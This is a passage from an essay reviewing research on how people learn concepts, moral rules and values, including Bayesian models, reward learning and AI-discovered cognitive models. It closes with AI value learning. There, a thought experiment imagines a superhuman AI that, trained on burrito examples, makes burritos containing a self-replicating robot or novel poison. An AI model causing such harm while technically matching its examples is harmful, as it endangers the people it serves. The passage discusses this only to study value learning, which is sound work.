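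They suggest representing a goal as a probability distribution over several programs, or as a program that makes random choices. For example, we might represent a pupil's idea of doing well in school by giving a probability of 0.5 to "pass every exam", 0.3 to "get mostly top marks" and 0.2 to "be in the top tenth of the class". If the pupil passes every exam but meets neither of the other criteria, the probability that they have done well is 0.5. Success would then be a matter of degree, like membership of a concept when a learner is unsure which rule is right. This would also make goals more like the probabilistic programs that Goodman and colleagues propose for concepts.

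But this assumes the pupil is choosing between definite tests of success. They may have none in mind, and may decide what counts as doing well only when they see their results or discover which subjects they enjoy. Researchers could investigate this by asking pupils to judge a series of imaginary school reports, then checking whether a small set of programs predicts their later judgements better than similarity to the earlier reports does.

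## Are moral rules learned in the way concepts are?

People invent some of their goals, but they learn most of their moral rules from others. A child hears "don't hit your sister" or "that isn't yours" and has to work out what else the rule forbids. This is similar to learning which shapes are "wudsy", and several researchers have explained it with the same Bayesian methods.

### Doing and allowing

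Many moral rules forbid people to do something without requiring them to stop others from doing it. Most people think they should keep their own promises, for example, but not that they must stop everyone else from breaking theirs. Adults rarely explain this difference to children. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that children infer it using the size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples.

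Suppose a nursery has a rule about toys on the floor. The rule might forbid only dropping toys there, or it might also forbid leaving toys that others have dropped. In one week, children drop toys four times and walk past dropped toys four times. The teacher picks one violation at random and says, "That's against the rule." Each case of dropping a toy has a 1/4 chance of being picked under the narrow rule, but only a 1/8 chance under the wide one. If a child starts out thinking the two rules equally likely, one example of dropping a toy raises the probability of the narrow rule to 2/3, and three raise it to 8/9. But if the teacher scolds someone for walking past a toy, the child can rule out the narrow rule.

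Nichols and colleagues tested the idea by teaching people unfamiliar rules through sample violations. After a single example in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule didn't forbid allowing it. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants extended a rule to cover allowing an outcome only if the examples included people who had failed to prevent it.

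One example is not much evidence, so participants may already have expected rules to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, asked whether people could have learned this expectation from other rules. In one study, participants learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. Those who had learned the wider rules were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three of the wider rules had a stronger effect than learning one.

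In the nursery example, if experience with other rules leads a child to give the wide rule a prior probability of 0.8, one example of dropping a toy raises the probability of the narrow rule only to 1/3. Ayars and Nichols's results show that people can revise their expectations about rules within a single experiment. But the results don't show that people originally learned to expect rules about doing, because experience might also change an innate expectation.

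The argument also depends on how adults choose their examples. If the teacher scolds children who drop toys but doesn't notice those who walk past toys on the floor, her silence about the second group is not evidence for the narrow rule. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), the philosopher Joshua May argues that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle can do so if children hear enough complaints about things people haven't done.

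Learners also have to decide whether actions that nobody has mentioned are allowed. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people who learn what is forbidden tend to assume everything else is allowed, while people who learn what is allowed tend to assume everything else is forbidden. Those who learned one rule of each kind usually assumed other actions were allowed, though people were less inclined to assume this about actions that could cause harm.

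### Whom a rule covers

Some moral rules apply only to certain people. An anthropologist reported in 1972 that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists attribute such rules to a bias towards thinking in terms of groups. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether the size principle could explain them instead.

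In the study, 480 adults saw an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each labelled "against the rule". They then judged whether others, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group, were breaking the rule.

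The researchers varied how much of the population belonged to the group in the video. Under the size principle, four violators from one group are stronger evidence for a narrow rule when that group is small. The table shows how often participants applied the rule to the other group, and the probability that a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would assign to a rule that applies to everyone.

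| Size of the group in the video | Participants | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 28% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

Because ribbons were equally common in both groups, an automatic tendency to link behaviour with groups can't explain why the answers changed with group size. Participants were also more willing than the Bayesian learner to apply the rule to everyone. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out favouring inclusive rules.

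However, no single starting preference fits all three results. To match participants' answers, the Bayesian learner would need starting odds in favour of the inclusive rule of about 240 to 1 in the 20 percent condition, 10 to 1 in the 50 percent condition, and 2 to 1 in the 80 percent condition. The three averages fit better if people started with no preference but gave the four examples together less weight than the model gives a single example. In the experiment on visual patterns, people also followed the size principle less strictly than the model did. Some preference for inclusive rules may still be needed to explain the version of the island with only one group, where about 70 percent of answers extended the rule to outsiders.

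Partington and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 children. Among seven- and eight-year-olds who applied the rule to the group in the video, 24 percent of responses extended it to everyone when that group was small, and about 55 percent did when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds extended it to everyone about 60 percent of the time, whether the group was small or large. Their judgements therefore didn't show the predicted effect, although their descriptions of the rule depended somewhat on group size.

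People can also use agreement to judge how widely a rule applies. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people treat consensus about a moral claim as evidence that it is true for everyone, not just for a particular group.

In daily life, most violations go unlabeled, and learners mostly see people obeying rules. *NormGym* (2026) studied how AI agents based on language models learn norms by interacting with others. The agents learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. One agent watched 173 moves that contradicted its belief about a norm, but changed the belief only after breaking the norm itself. People doing the task said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

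### How much other people count

Many moral decisions involve weighing one person's welfare against another's, which a list of forbidden acts can't settle. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model these decisions with a utility function that includes the welfare of others:

U(i) = (1 − γ) × R(i) + γ × Σ α(i, j) × R(j)

Here R(i) is person i's own welfare, R(j) is the welfare of another person j, and the sum runs over everyone else. The number γ controls how much i cares about others in general, and α(i, j) controls how much i cares about j in particular.

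Nobody could learn a separate α for every person they might meet. In the model, α instead comes from general principles:

α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + Σ w(i, p) × f(p, i, j)

The function f returns 1 if principle p applies to the two people and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight that i gives the principle. The principles cover oneself, family, members of one's group, people one exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. The term φ represents any special attachment that the principles don't explain.

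Suppose Maria gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.4 to family and 0.1 to all people, which makes γ equal to 0.5. She can give up 10 units of welfare to give someone else 30. Her brother counts both as family and as a person, so his α is 0.5. The utility of helping him is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5, compared with 0 for doing nothing. For a stranger, α is 0.1 and the utility is −3.5. Maria will probably help her brother but not the stranger.

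A learner can infer Maria's weights from her choices, as in inverse planning. The model also assumes that people in the same group tend to have similar weights. The learner estimates each person's weights and the group's averages together, which is called hierarchical inference. If Maria's neighbours put their families first, the learner will expect Maria to do the same, even before seeing her make a decision.

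Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw decisions by her own family and group. She quickly inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. The researchers wanted to explain how children learn from limited evidence, but the smallest set of observations they show contains 500 decisions.

### From other people's values to one's own

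A child could know exactly how her mother weighs people's interests without doing the same herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add a separate process in which a learner, L, moves her own weights closer to those of the people she cares about. She chooses weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ α(L, i) × Σ [w(L, p) − w(i, p)]²

The inner sum measures how far her weights are from person i's across all the principles. The outer sum adds up these differences, counting the people she cares about most more heavily. Suppose a girl cares three times as much about her mother as about her uncle. Her mother gives family a weight of 0.4, and her uncle gives it 0.8. The girl's best weight for family is then (3 × 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.5. Her new values may lead her to care about more people, whose values influence her in turn.

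This process spreads existing values but can't explain how a society comes to care about people whom nobody valued before. To explain that, the model includes another process, in which people adjust their principles to fit their feelings. A father who is prejudiced against gay people might discover that his own child is gay and give more weight to people in general. He might instead make an exception for his child, or love the child less. In the model, hatred of one person can also narrow someone's principles.

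In one simulated society, people initially cared mostly about their families and groups. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, concern for people in general became dominant within three generations. This took about ten generations when people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often. When people didn't adjust their principles to fit their feelings, their values changed little or not at all.

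These results all come from simulations, so they show that the assumptions could produce rapid moral change, not that real societies change this way. May describes a real case that fits, the shift in American attitudes towards gay people. Attitudes changed across many age groups and religious denominations, so the replacement of older generations can explain only a small part of the change. May thinks a larger factor was that people already loved friends and relatives who later came out, and resolved the inconsistency by becoming more accepting.

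A related model has been tested against data from people. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants chose between two ways of distributing payoffs between themselves and another player, and predicted the choices of others. A Bayesian model that infers how someone weighs their own payoff, the other player's payoff and inequality matched these predictions better than non-Bayesian models did, and better than over 15,000 models that sort people into distinct types.

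When choosing for themselves, participants disliked being ahead of the other player more than being behind, but they initially expected others to dislike being behind more. The weights people attribute to others can therefore differ from the weights that guide people's actual choices. In this model and the one by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, values are mostly lists of weights, so the results support Bayesian learning of values more than they support the idea that values are programs.

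### Other explanations of moral rules

John Mikhail and other nativists argue that people are born with a moral grammar, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they are born with the basis for language. Parents mostly tell young children "no" or "don't", yet children come to make distinctions nobody has taught them, such as between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Nichols replies that the size principle lets children infer such distinctions from the evidence they do get.

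But Fodor's objection applies here too. A child who compares "don't cause this" with "don't cause or allow this" must already distinguish causing from allowing. That distinction could come from a special moral faculty or from a more general understanding of actions.

The child also has to work out what the person in each example intended. If a boy sets off a fire alarm and a classmate cries, he may have wanted to upset her, or her tears may have been a side effect. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent*, point out that many theories of moral judgement ignore this problem or assume a solution without evidence.

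Other theories give emotions the main role. Most people think it is permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of the train to save five. Some psychologists attribute this difference to the emotional force of imagining the push. Nichols and Mallon (*Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, 2006) found a similar difference in versions of the dilemmas with as little emotional force as possible. They also found that people distinguish between breaking a moral rule and doing something wrong all things considered, so knowing the rule doesn't always settle the judgement.

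Emotions seem to affect whether people see a rule as moral or conventional. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), Nichols found that people treat disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, less like breaches of convention and more like moral violations. May adds that children might learn the exceptions to a rule partly from experience, for instance by discovering that white lies go unpunished and that being told one often doesn't hurt.

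People might also reach moral rules by thinking about what everyone could agree to. Two neighbours who share a driveway could work out a fair parking rule without ever seeing anyone break it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that moral principles could come from real or imagined bargaining of this kind, and see the idea as compatible with their own. If so, statistical learning might explain how people pick up existing rules, but not how they devise new ones.

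*Learning social rules* raises the related objection that people who understand what a rule is for can extend it to new cases, close loopholes or reject it. A law that lets only men vote, for example, is hard to justify by any purpose the right to vote might serve. But the ribbon rule has no apparent purpose, so participants had little to go on except the examples. Researchers would need to test rules with clear purposes to find out whether people still rely on the size principle when they can reason about a rule's purpose.

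### Knowing a rule and caring about it

Learning what a rule forbids is a form of concept learning, because the learner has to sort actions into those that break the rule and those that don't. Being motivated to follow the rule takes more than knowing what it forbids. The participants in the island experiment never had to obey the rule about ribbons, and could answer every question correctly without caring about it. Similarly, a tourist can learn which foods a religion forbids and keep eating them at home.

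In *Rational Rules*, which shares its name with the earlier model of concept learning, Nichols argues that representing a rule in a basic way automatically brings some motivation to follow it. If he is right, learning a rule and being moved by it are closely connected. The tourist might be an exception because they don't think the rule applies to them. But even someone who follows a rule need not care about what it protects. One person may refrain from stealing because it is forbidden, and another because they don't want to hurt the owner. They would agree on which acts count as stealing, but might behave differently if the rule were abolished.

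To measure motivation, researchers could give people a reason to break a rule they have just learned, such as a small payment, and see how much they turn down when they think nobody is watching. Stanley and colleagues measured how much people will give up for a stranger, but not how they came to care about strangers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model the step from knowing someone's values to sharing them, but the child in their simulations starts out attached to a caregiver, and the researchers choose how strongly. The model can then predict whom else she will come to care about, but it doesn't explain how she came to care about anyone in the first place.

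## Do a person's own preferences have the form of a program?

People can learn a rule without caring about it, so evidence about how they learn rules can't show how their minds represent what they want. The claim that preferences are programs could also mean at least three things.

The *description claim* is that we can write a person's preferences as a program. This is true, but it is also true of anything a computer can calculate. If Maria prefers the train to the car, a one-line program can return "train" whenever both are available. We could also write a program that describes how a thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves.

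The *concept claim* is that people use their concepts when they evaluate things. Maria can't want to visit her grandmother without the concept GRANDMOTHER, so if that concept is a program, her desire involves a program. But the wanting itself might be only a good feeling attached to the thought of the visit. Researchers can test the concept claim by changing how someone classifies a thing. If the claim is true, a person who avoids nuts should refuse a pesto they have always enjoyed once they learn that it contains cashews.

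The *assembly claim* is that the mind builds the evaluation itself from reusable parts and runs it at the moment of choice. If so, people should be able to evaluate combinations they have never experienced, and a preference should change as soon as one of its parts does. But a mind could do one without the other. It could calculate every choice with one fixed formula, or build a value from parts once and store the result.

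### Wanting things in combination

The value of a thing often depends on a person's circumstances and what else they have. A bicycle wheel is worth little without a frame, an umbrella is useful only if it might rain, and a third sandwich is less appealing than the first. A program can represent these preferences, but a list with one fixed number for each item can't.

Bergen and colleagues tested only how people judge such preferences in others, and there is a simpler explanation for some of these cases. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that the mind keeps track of a current state and a desired state, called a set-point, for needs such as food and water. The value of an action is how much closer it brings the person to the set-point:

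value = distance before − distance after

Suppose someone is 3 units short of both food and water. Their distance from the set-point is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. One unit of each would reduce it to √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, while two units of food would reduce it only to √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The person will therefore prefer one unit of each. Once they are full, more food brings them no closer to the set-point, so they stop wanting it.

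Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn set-points for things like financial stability, moral worth and health. They cite an experiment in which people had to keep different assets in balance. Participants' choices depended on what they needed as well as the options available.

These preferences change with the situation, but only the numbers in the formula change. They are evidence that people calculate values on the spot, but much weaker evidence that people build each evaluation from parts. Bob's desire for coffee and milk, or else tea, and then a scone would be a better test, because a distance can't easily represent "or else" or "then". The games that participants invented in Davidson and colleagues' study have this structure, but the participants may have added some of it when they explained their goals.

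### Values that depend on other values

People often want one thing because they want another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this makes values much more predictable than they seem. De Font-Reaulx uses "value" broadly to mean how a person would judge any outcome they encountered. For example, Emmanuel Macron's cousin almost certainly doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We can predict this without knowing how the cousin has behaved around scorpions, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin presumably cares about, such as staying healthy.

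De Font-Reaulx expresses the idea as a formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here V(o) is the total value of outcome o, and r(o) is its value for its own sake. The sum runs over every other outcome x that o makes more or less likely. The impact on x is the difference o makes to expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

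Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The vaccine's impact is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If she gives the injection itself a value of −2 because it will make her arm sore, its total value is 4. If she learns she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and the total to −2, so she should no longer want the injection.

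A utility function could give vaccination the same value of 4, but it wouldn't record that Miriam wants the vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. Without that reason, we couldn't predict that she would change her mind if she were immune.

Reasons also help people apply old values to new situations. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of American property law, which traditionally held that landowners owned all the air above their land. Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have let landowners forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that this seemed acceptable because it allowed air travel while taking little from landowners. Someone who knew only that people favoured the old rule couldn't have predicted the compromise.

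These examples support the concept claim, because Miriam has to understand what a vaccine does before she can want one for this reason. They are weaker evidence for the assembly claim. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain calculates expected value, but Miriam need not repeat the calculation every time she thinks about vaccines. She may have decided years ago that they are worthwhile and remembered only the conclusion. If so, she might still feel she ought to get the injection after learning she is immune.

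The formula also leaves open where the most basic values come from. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's observation that a man may exercise to stay healthy, and want to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can't give any further reason for hating pain.

### Preferences made up when someone asks

If people had a settled value for each option, it shouldn't matter how a researcher asks about it. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that it can matter a great deal. They asked people about pairs of bets like these:

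| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Riskier | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and 73 percent did this every time they chose the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much less common. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

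One explanation is that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the risk. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than report one they already have.

This is strong evidence against a single stored ranking of the bets. It is less clearly evidence against the assembly claim, that people also work out their preferences at the moment of choice. We could write a program that starts from the prize when asked for a price and from the odds when asked for a choice. But we would be adding those instructions because we already knew the results. To support the assembly claim, the program would have to predict how people respond to a new kind of question.

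Preferences between unfamiliar bets may also be unusually easy to change, because most people have had less practice choosing between such bets than deciding whether they like familiar things such as coffee. A constructed preference can also become more settled. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* found that choosing between options changes how people value them later.

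### Stored values and habits

Instead of working out what something is worth, the mind could store a value and update it with experience. Suppose Bob expects the coffee at a new café to be worth 4 out of 10, but it turns out to be worth 8. If he moves a quarter of the way towards the new result, his stored value becomes

4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4) = 5

Researchers call this kind of learning "model-free", because Bob doesn't need to know why the coffee is good. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) contrasts it with "model-based" evaluation, which uses knowledge of the world to predict what will happen and how good it will be. Stored values are quick to use but can go out of date. If the café switches to worse beans, Bob's stored value will stay the same until he tastes the new coffee.

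The psychologist Christopher Adams tested for stored values in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets, so that they no longer wanted any. In the final test, pressing the lever produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn from new pellets. The rats that had been made ill pressed less than the others if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but about as much if they had earned 500.

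This counts against the assembly claim for well-practised actions, since the rats kept working for something they no longer wanted. Habits like this have been harder to create in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people keep responding for an outcome that had lost its value.

People may use both methods at once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a game in which each of two opening choices led to its own second stage about 70 percent of the time and to the other choice's stage the rest of the time. Suppose a player reaches the less likely stage and wins money there. A player who relies on stored values will repeat the opening choice because it was rewarded, while one who plans ahead will switch, because the other choice is more likely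 to lead back to that stage. People's choices showed signs of both strategies.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a want that changed without new experience. Robinson and Berridge taught 12 rats that the appearance of one lever meant an unpleasant squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever meant sugar water, and a third meant nothing. The liquid went straight into the rats' mouths whatever they did. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

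After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats drugs that mimicked a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers, so they weren't simply more excitable. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the lever lost much of its appeal, even though they hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

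A value stored from past experience of the lever would have been negative. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted salt and evaluated the salt according to their current needs. This is strong evidence that animals can calculate a value when they need it. It also gives some support to a modest version of the concept claim, because the value depended on how the rats represented the outcome.

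Robinson and Berridge explain the change using a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out later rewards, it is

pull of the cue = learned value + log κ

where κ represents the state of the brain and is normally 1, which makes log κ equal to 0. If the lever's learned value is −3 and κ rises to 100, the pull rises to about 1.6 using natural logarithms. The rats don't need to learn anything new for the sign to change. But κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the others, so the brain must somehow match the cue to the need.

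Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a way to do this. In their model, an animal learns separately how much of each kind of reward a cue predicts, then weights these predictions by its current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Each V on the right is the prediction for one kind of reward, and each m is the weight the animal currently gives it. The table uses made-up numbers to show how this could work. Salt normally has a weight of −1, but 2 when the rat is short of it, while sugar always has a weight of 1.

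| Lever | Salt predicted | Sugar predicted | Normal value | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 5 | 0 | −5 | 10 |
| Sugar | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model reproduces the rats' sudden change in behaviour using only multiplication and addition. Millidge and colleagues also point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs, so this ability probably doesn't require elaborate planning. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey and found that some responded most to cues for food and others to cues for juice, which fits the model. They describe this test as preliminary because the data came from one animal.

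So the salt experiment provides little evidence that wants have the structure of programs. But weighting works only for kinds of reward the animal already tracks. It wouldn't explain how Miriam could work out the value of a new vaccine from a description of what it does.

The type of behaviour may matter too. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, rats that had learned to do something to get salt didn't do it more when they became short of salt until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue, like their lever, can become attractive in itself, while decisions about what to do rely more on memories of how good the result was.

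Changes in the opposite direction can also be quick. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) measured the dopamine that rats released when they noticed a cue for food. This dopamine release fell soon after the rats had eaten their fill, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding.

### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala proposes that human values such as honesty and freedom, though they seem very different from a rat's need for salt, also come from learning about reward. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each situation. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that represent the brain's value function. In this account, people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and come to value those situations for their own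 sake. The good or bad feelings attached to a concept record its value.

These feelings can depend on the situation. Someone who normally enjoys a street may start to dislike it when walking there alone at night. The feelings can also spread from one situation to another. A person who is afraid of snakes might avoid the zoo, then become anxious about meeting anyone who might invite them there. Similarly, an agent that learns from rewards passes the value of a situation back to the situations that lead to it.

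Sotala also cites an AI system that learned to play Atari games. Its internal representations of two screens were similar when it predicted similar scores from them, even if the screens looked different. Learning from reward can therefore organise concepts by their value, but this example doesn't show that human values form this way.

The proposal is close to the concept claim, but it doesn't require concepts to be programs. Sotala describes them as points or regions in a space, which is closer to the vector account. The feeling attached to a concept also doesn't need to have any parts.

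Sotala acknowledges several limits of the proposal. People can want things they don't like, so feelings may not capture everything that motivates them. The proposal can represent a drug user's desire to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it doesn't fully explain why the person keeps taking the drug. When Sotala wrote the paper, the proposal was also too vague to make new predictions.

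Beren Millidge, who led the work on reward bases, gives language and culture a larger role in a more speculative account. People learn concepts such as fairness mainly from what others say and write, and ideas that often appear together become close together in the mind. Rewards and punishments, such as praise and blame, attach good or bad feelings to some of these concepts, and the feelings spread to neighbouring concepts. This could explain why people who share one political opinion often share others that have no logical connection to it. It could also explain why people's values conflict, since nothing in this process makes those values consistent. Millidge thinks people can still plan around a value, for example by asking what an honest person would do.

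On this account, someone might come to like a policy just because they often hear about it alongside one they already support. On de Font-Reaulx's account, they should like it only if they think it would help bring about something they care about. Researchers could compare the two accounts by presenting some people with the two policies together and giving others a reason to think the policies have the same effects. Both might change people's opinions, so the experiment would need to measure the size of each effect.

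Goals may also shape concepts. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of choosing a route to the park. Someone who only wants to get there can treat all the routes as the same, but someone who also wants a coffee from their favourite café needs to distinguish the routes that pass it. The paper's theory draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group things by the purpose they serve. If this is right, we can't fully explain someone's concepts first and then add their values, because the concepts already depend partly on what the person wants.

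### Programs that predict choices

Researchers can also start with people's choices and search for a program that predicts them. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, had a language model repeatedly write and revise programs, and kept those that predicted choices better. The data came from humans, rats and fruit flies that had learned which options were most rewarding. For each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best existing models.

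In a follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues looked for programs that were simple as well as accurate. They used five datasets, including one from monkeys. The most accurate programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did, but were long and repetitive, so the researchers had the language model simplify them. Of the 58 programs they tested, 54 predicted choices significantly better than experts' handwritten models. The simplest also took less effort to read than the experts' models, according to a standard measure for code.

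In the human task, people repeatedly chose one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. If someone presses a key and gets 60 points, the programs replace that key's old value with 60 and move the values of the other keys towards the average of recent rewards. Older rewards from the key therefore no longer make it more attractive, but they raise the average, which makes the other keys more attractive. This led to a surprising prediction that a high reward on the last turn should encourage people to repeat their choice, while earlier high rewards should encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data.

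Finding a new pattern is good evidence that a program has captured something real about behaviour. But the person may not be running that program. The language model had first written the rule for the chosen key as gradual learning:

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value)

When the learning rate is 1, its maximum, the old value cancels out and the new value is just the reward. A mind that adjusts its values this way would therefore make the same choices as one that remembers only the last reward, although the two work differently.

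Systems that aren't written as programs can also predict choices well. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks with only one to four units often predicted choices better than standard models of human and animal learning. Researchers who search only for programs will find a program, so a successful search mostly supports the claim that a program can describe a person's preferences.

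These programs also receive the reward as an input, so they model how someone learns which key gives the most points, but not why the person wants points. The monkey data are closer to addressing that second question. Monkeys chose between pictures that gave different chances of a reward, and researchers sometimes introduced a new picture. Earlier models treated the appeal of a new picture as extra expected reward. Most of the discovered programs tracked novelty separately from expected reward, and they better predicted how strongly the monkeys were drawn to new pictures. The monkeys' preferences may therefore depend on at least two separate values.

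Kasenberg and colleagues warn that the programs may not match the mechanisms in the brain and should be treated as hypotheses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) gives a similar caution about the programs it found for repeated rock-paper-scissors.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) suggests that brain data could help choose between programs that predict the same behaviour. For example, if monkeys track novelty separately, researchers might find brain activity that depends on how new a picture is but not on how much reward it predicts. Disrupting that activity should make the monkeys less drawn to new pictures without affecting how they learn from rewards.

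## Can a person's values be inferred by searching for the simplest program?

People can often learn a concept from a few examples because they favour simple explanations. Perhaps they could learn someone's values the same way, by looking for the simplest program that would produce that person's past choices. If so, a machine might be able to do it too.

In a forum post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, Steiner expresses a related hope that a machine could learn human values from far fewer examples. Many proposals for teaching values to a machine relied on huge numbers of labelled examples. Steiner worries that a machine trained this way might learn to recognise what people can be persuaded is good rather than what is good. People need far fewer examples because they already know a lot about the world. Steiner suggests that a machine should likewise learn about the world mostly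 by observation, then use a few examples to pick out the concept of good. It should also store the examples so that it can reinterpret them as its understanding improves.

### What examples leave out

One commenter replied with a thought experiment. Suppose we want an AI with superhuman engineering skills to make a burrito. We show it millions of good burritos, along with millions of bad ones and other objects, and ask for something more like the good ones. It might make a burrito that contains a tiny self-replicating robot or a poison that has never existed. The burrito would otherwise resemble the good examples, and none of the bad examples contained such a robot either. The examples include only things that people or nature have been able to make, but the AI could make many others.

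The size principle doesn't solve this problem. Nobody could have made a burrito with a robot inside, so the examples of good burritos would lack robots whether or not people minded them. The lack of robots would be strong evidence that robots are unacceptable if the examples had been drawn at random from all the acceptable burritos that could exist. The examples would also lack any harmless vegetable that nobody has bred yet. To tell these cases apart, a learner has to know that people eat burritos and don't want to be hurt. Another comment in the discussion makes the similar point that a million detailed scans of burritos might not teach even a superintelligence about safety, and that it would help to observe what happens when people eat them.

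### Different motives for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour, which would tell a learner much more than scans of burritos, is not enough to infer their values. They explain behaviour using a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces any given behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function.

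In the earlier example of Maria's trip to her father's house, the train scored 110, the car 80 and staying at home 0. The table shows four explanations of why she takes the train.

| Train | Car | Home | How Maria chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 80 | 0 | She picks the highest score |
| −110 | −80 | 0 | She picks the lowest score |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | She takes the train whatever the scores |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | She picks the highest score, and whatever she does scores 1 |

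These explanations predict the same actions from Maria but imply different things about what would be good for her. If she picks the option that scores highest on the original reward function, a friend could help by finding her a faster train. If she picks the option that scores lowest on the reversed one, the friend should keep her at home. If every option scores 0, there is no point in helping her. If whatever she does scores 1, she never makes a mistake, even when she gets on the wrong train.

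A simplicity prior can't rule out the reversed version. The original reward function subtracts points for travel time and adds points on arrival. The reversed version swaps "add" and "subtract" and changes the planner from "pick the highest" to "pick the lowest". The two programs are equally long, so they have the same prior. They also always predict the same behaviour, so their likelihoods stay equal however much we observe Maria.

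Simplicity may even favour the explanation in which Maria wants nothing. Suppose we find the shortest combination of planner and reward function that produces everything she would ever do. With a few extra instructions, we can turn it into a planner that produces the same behaviour and ignores its reward function. Therefore

length of (planner that ignores rewards, zero rewards) ≤ length of shortest combination + c

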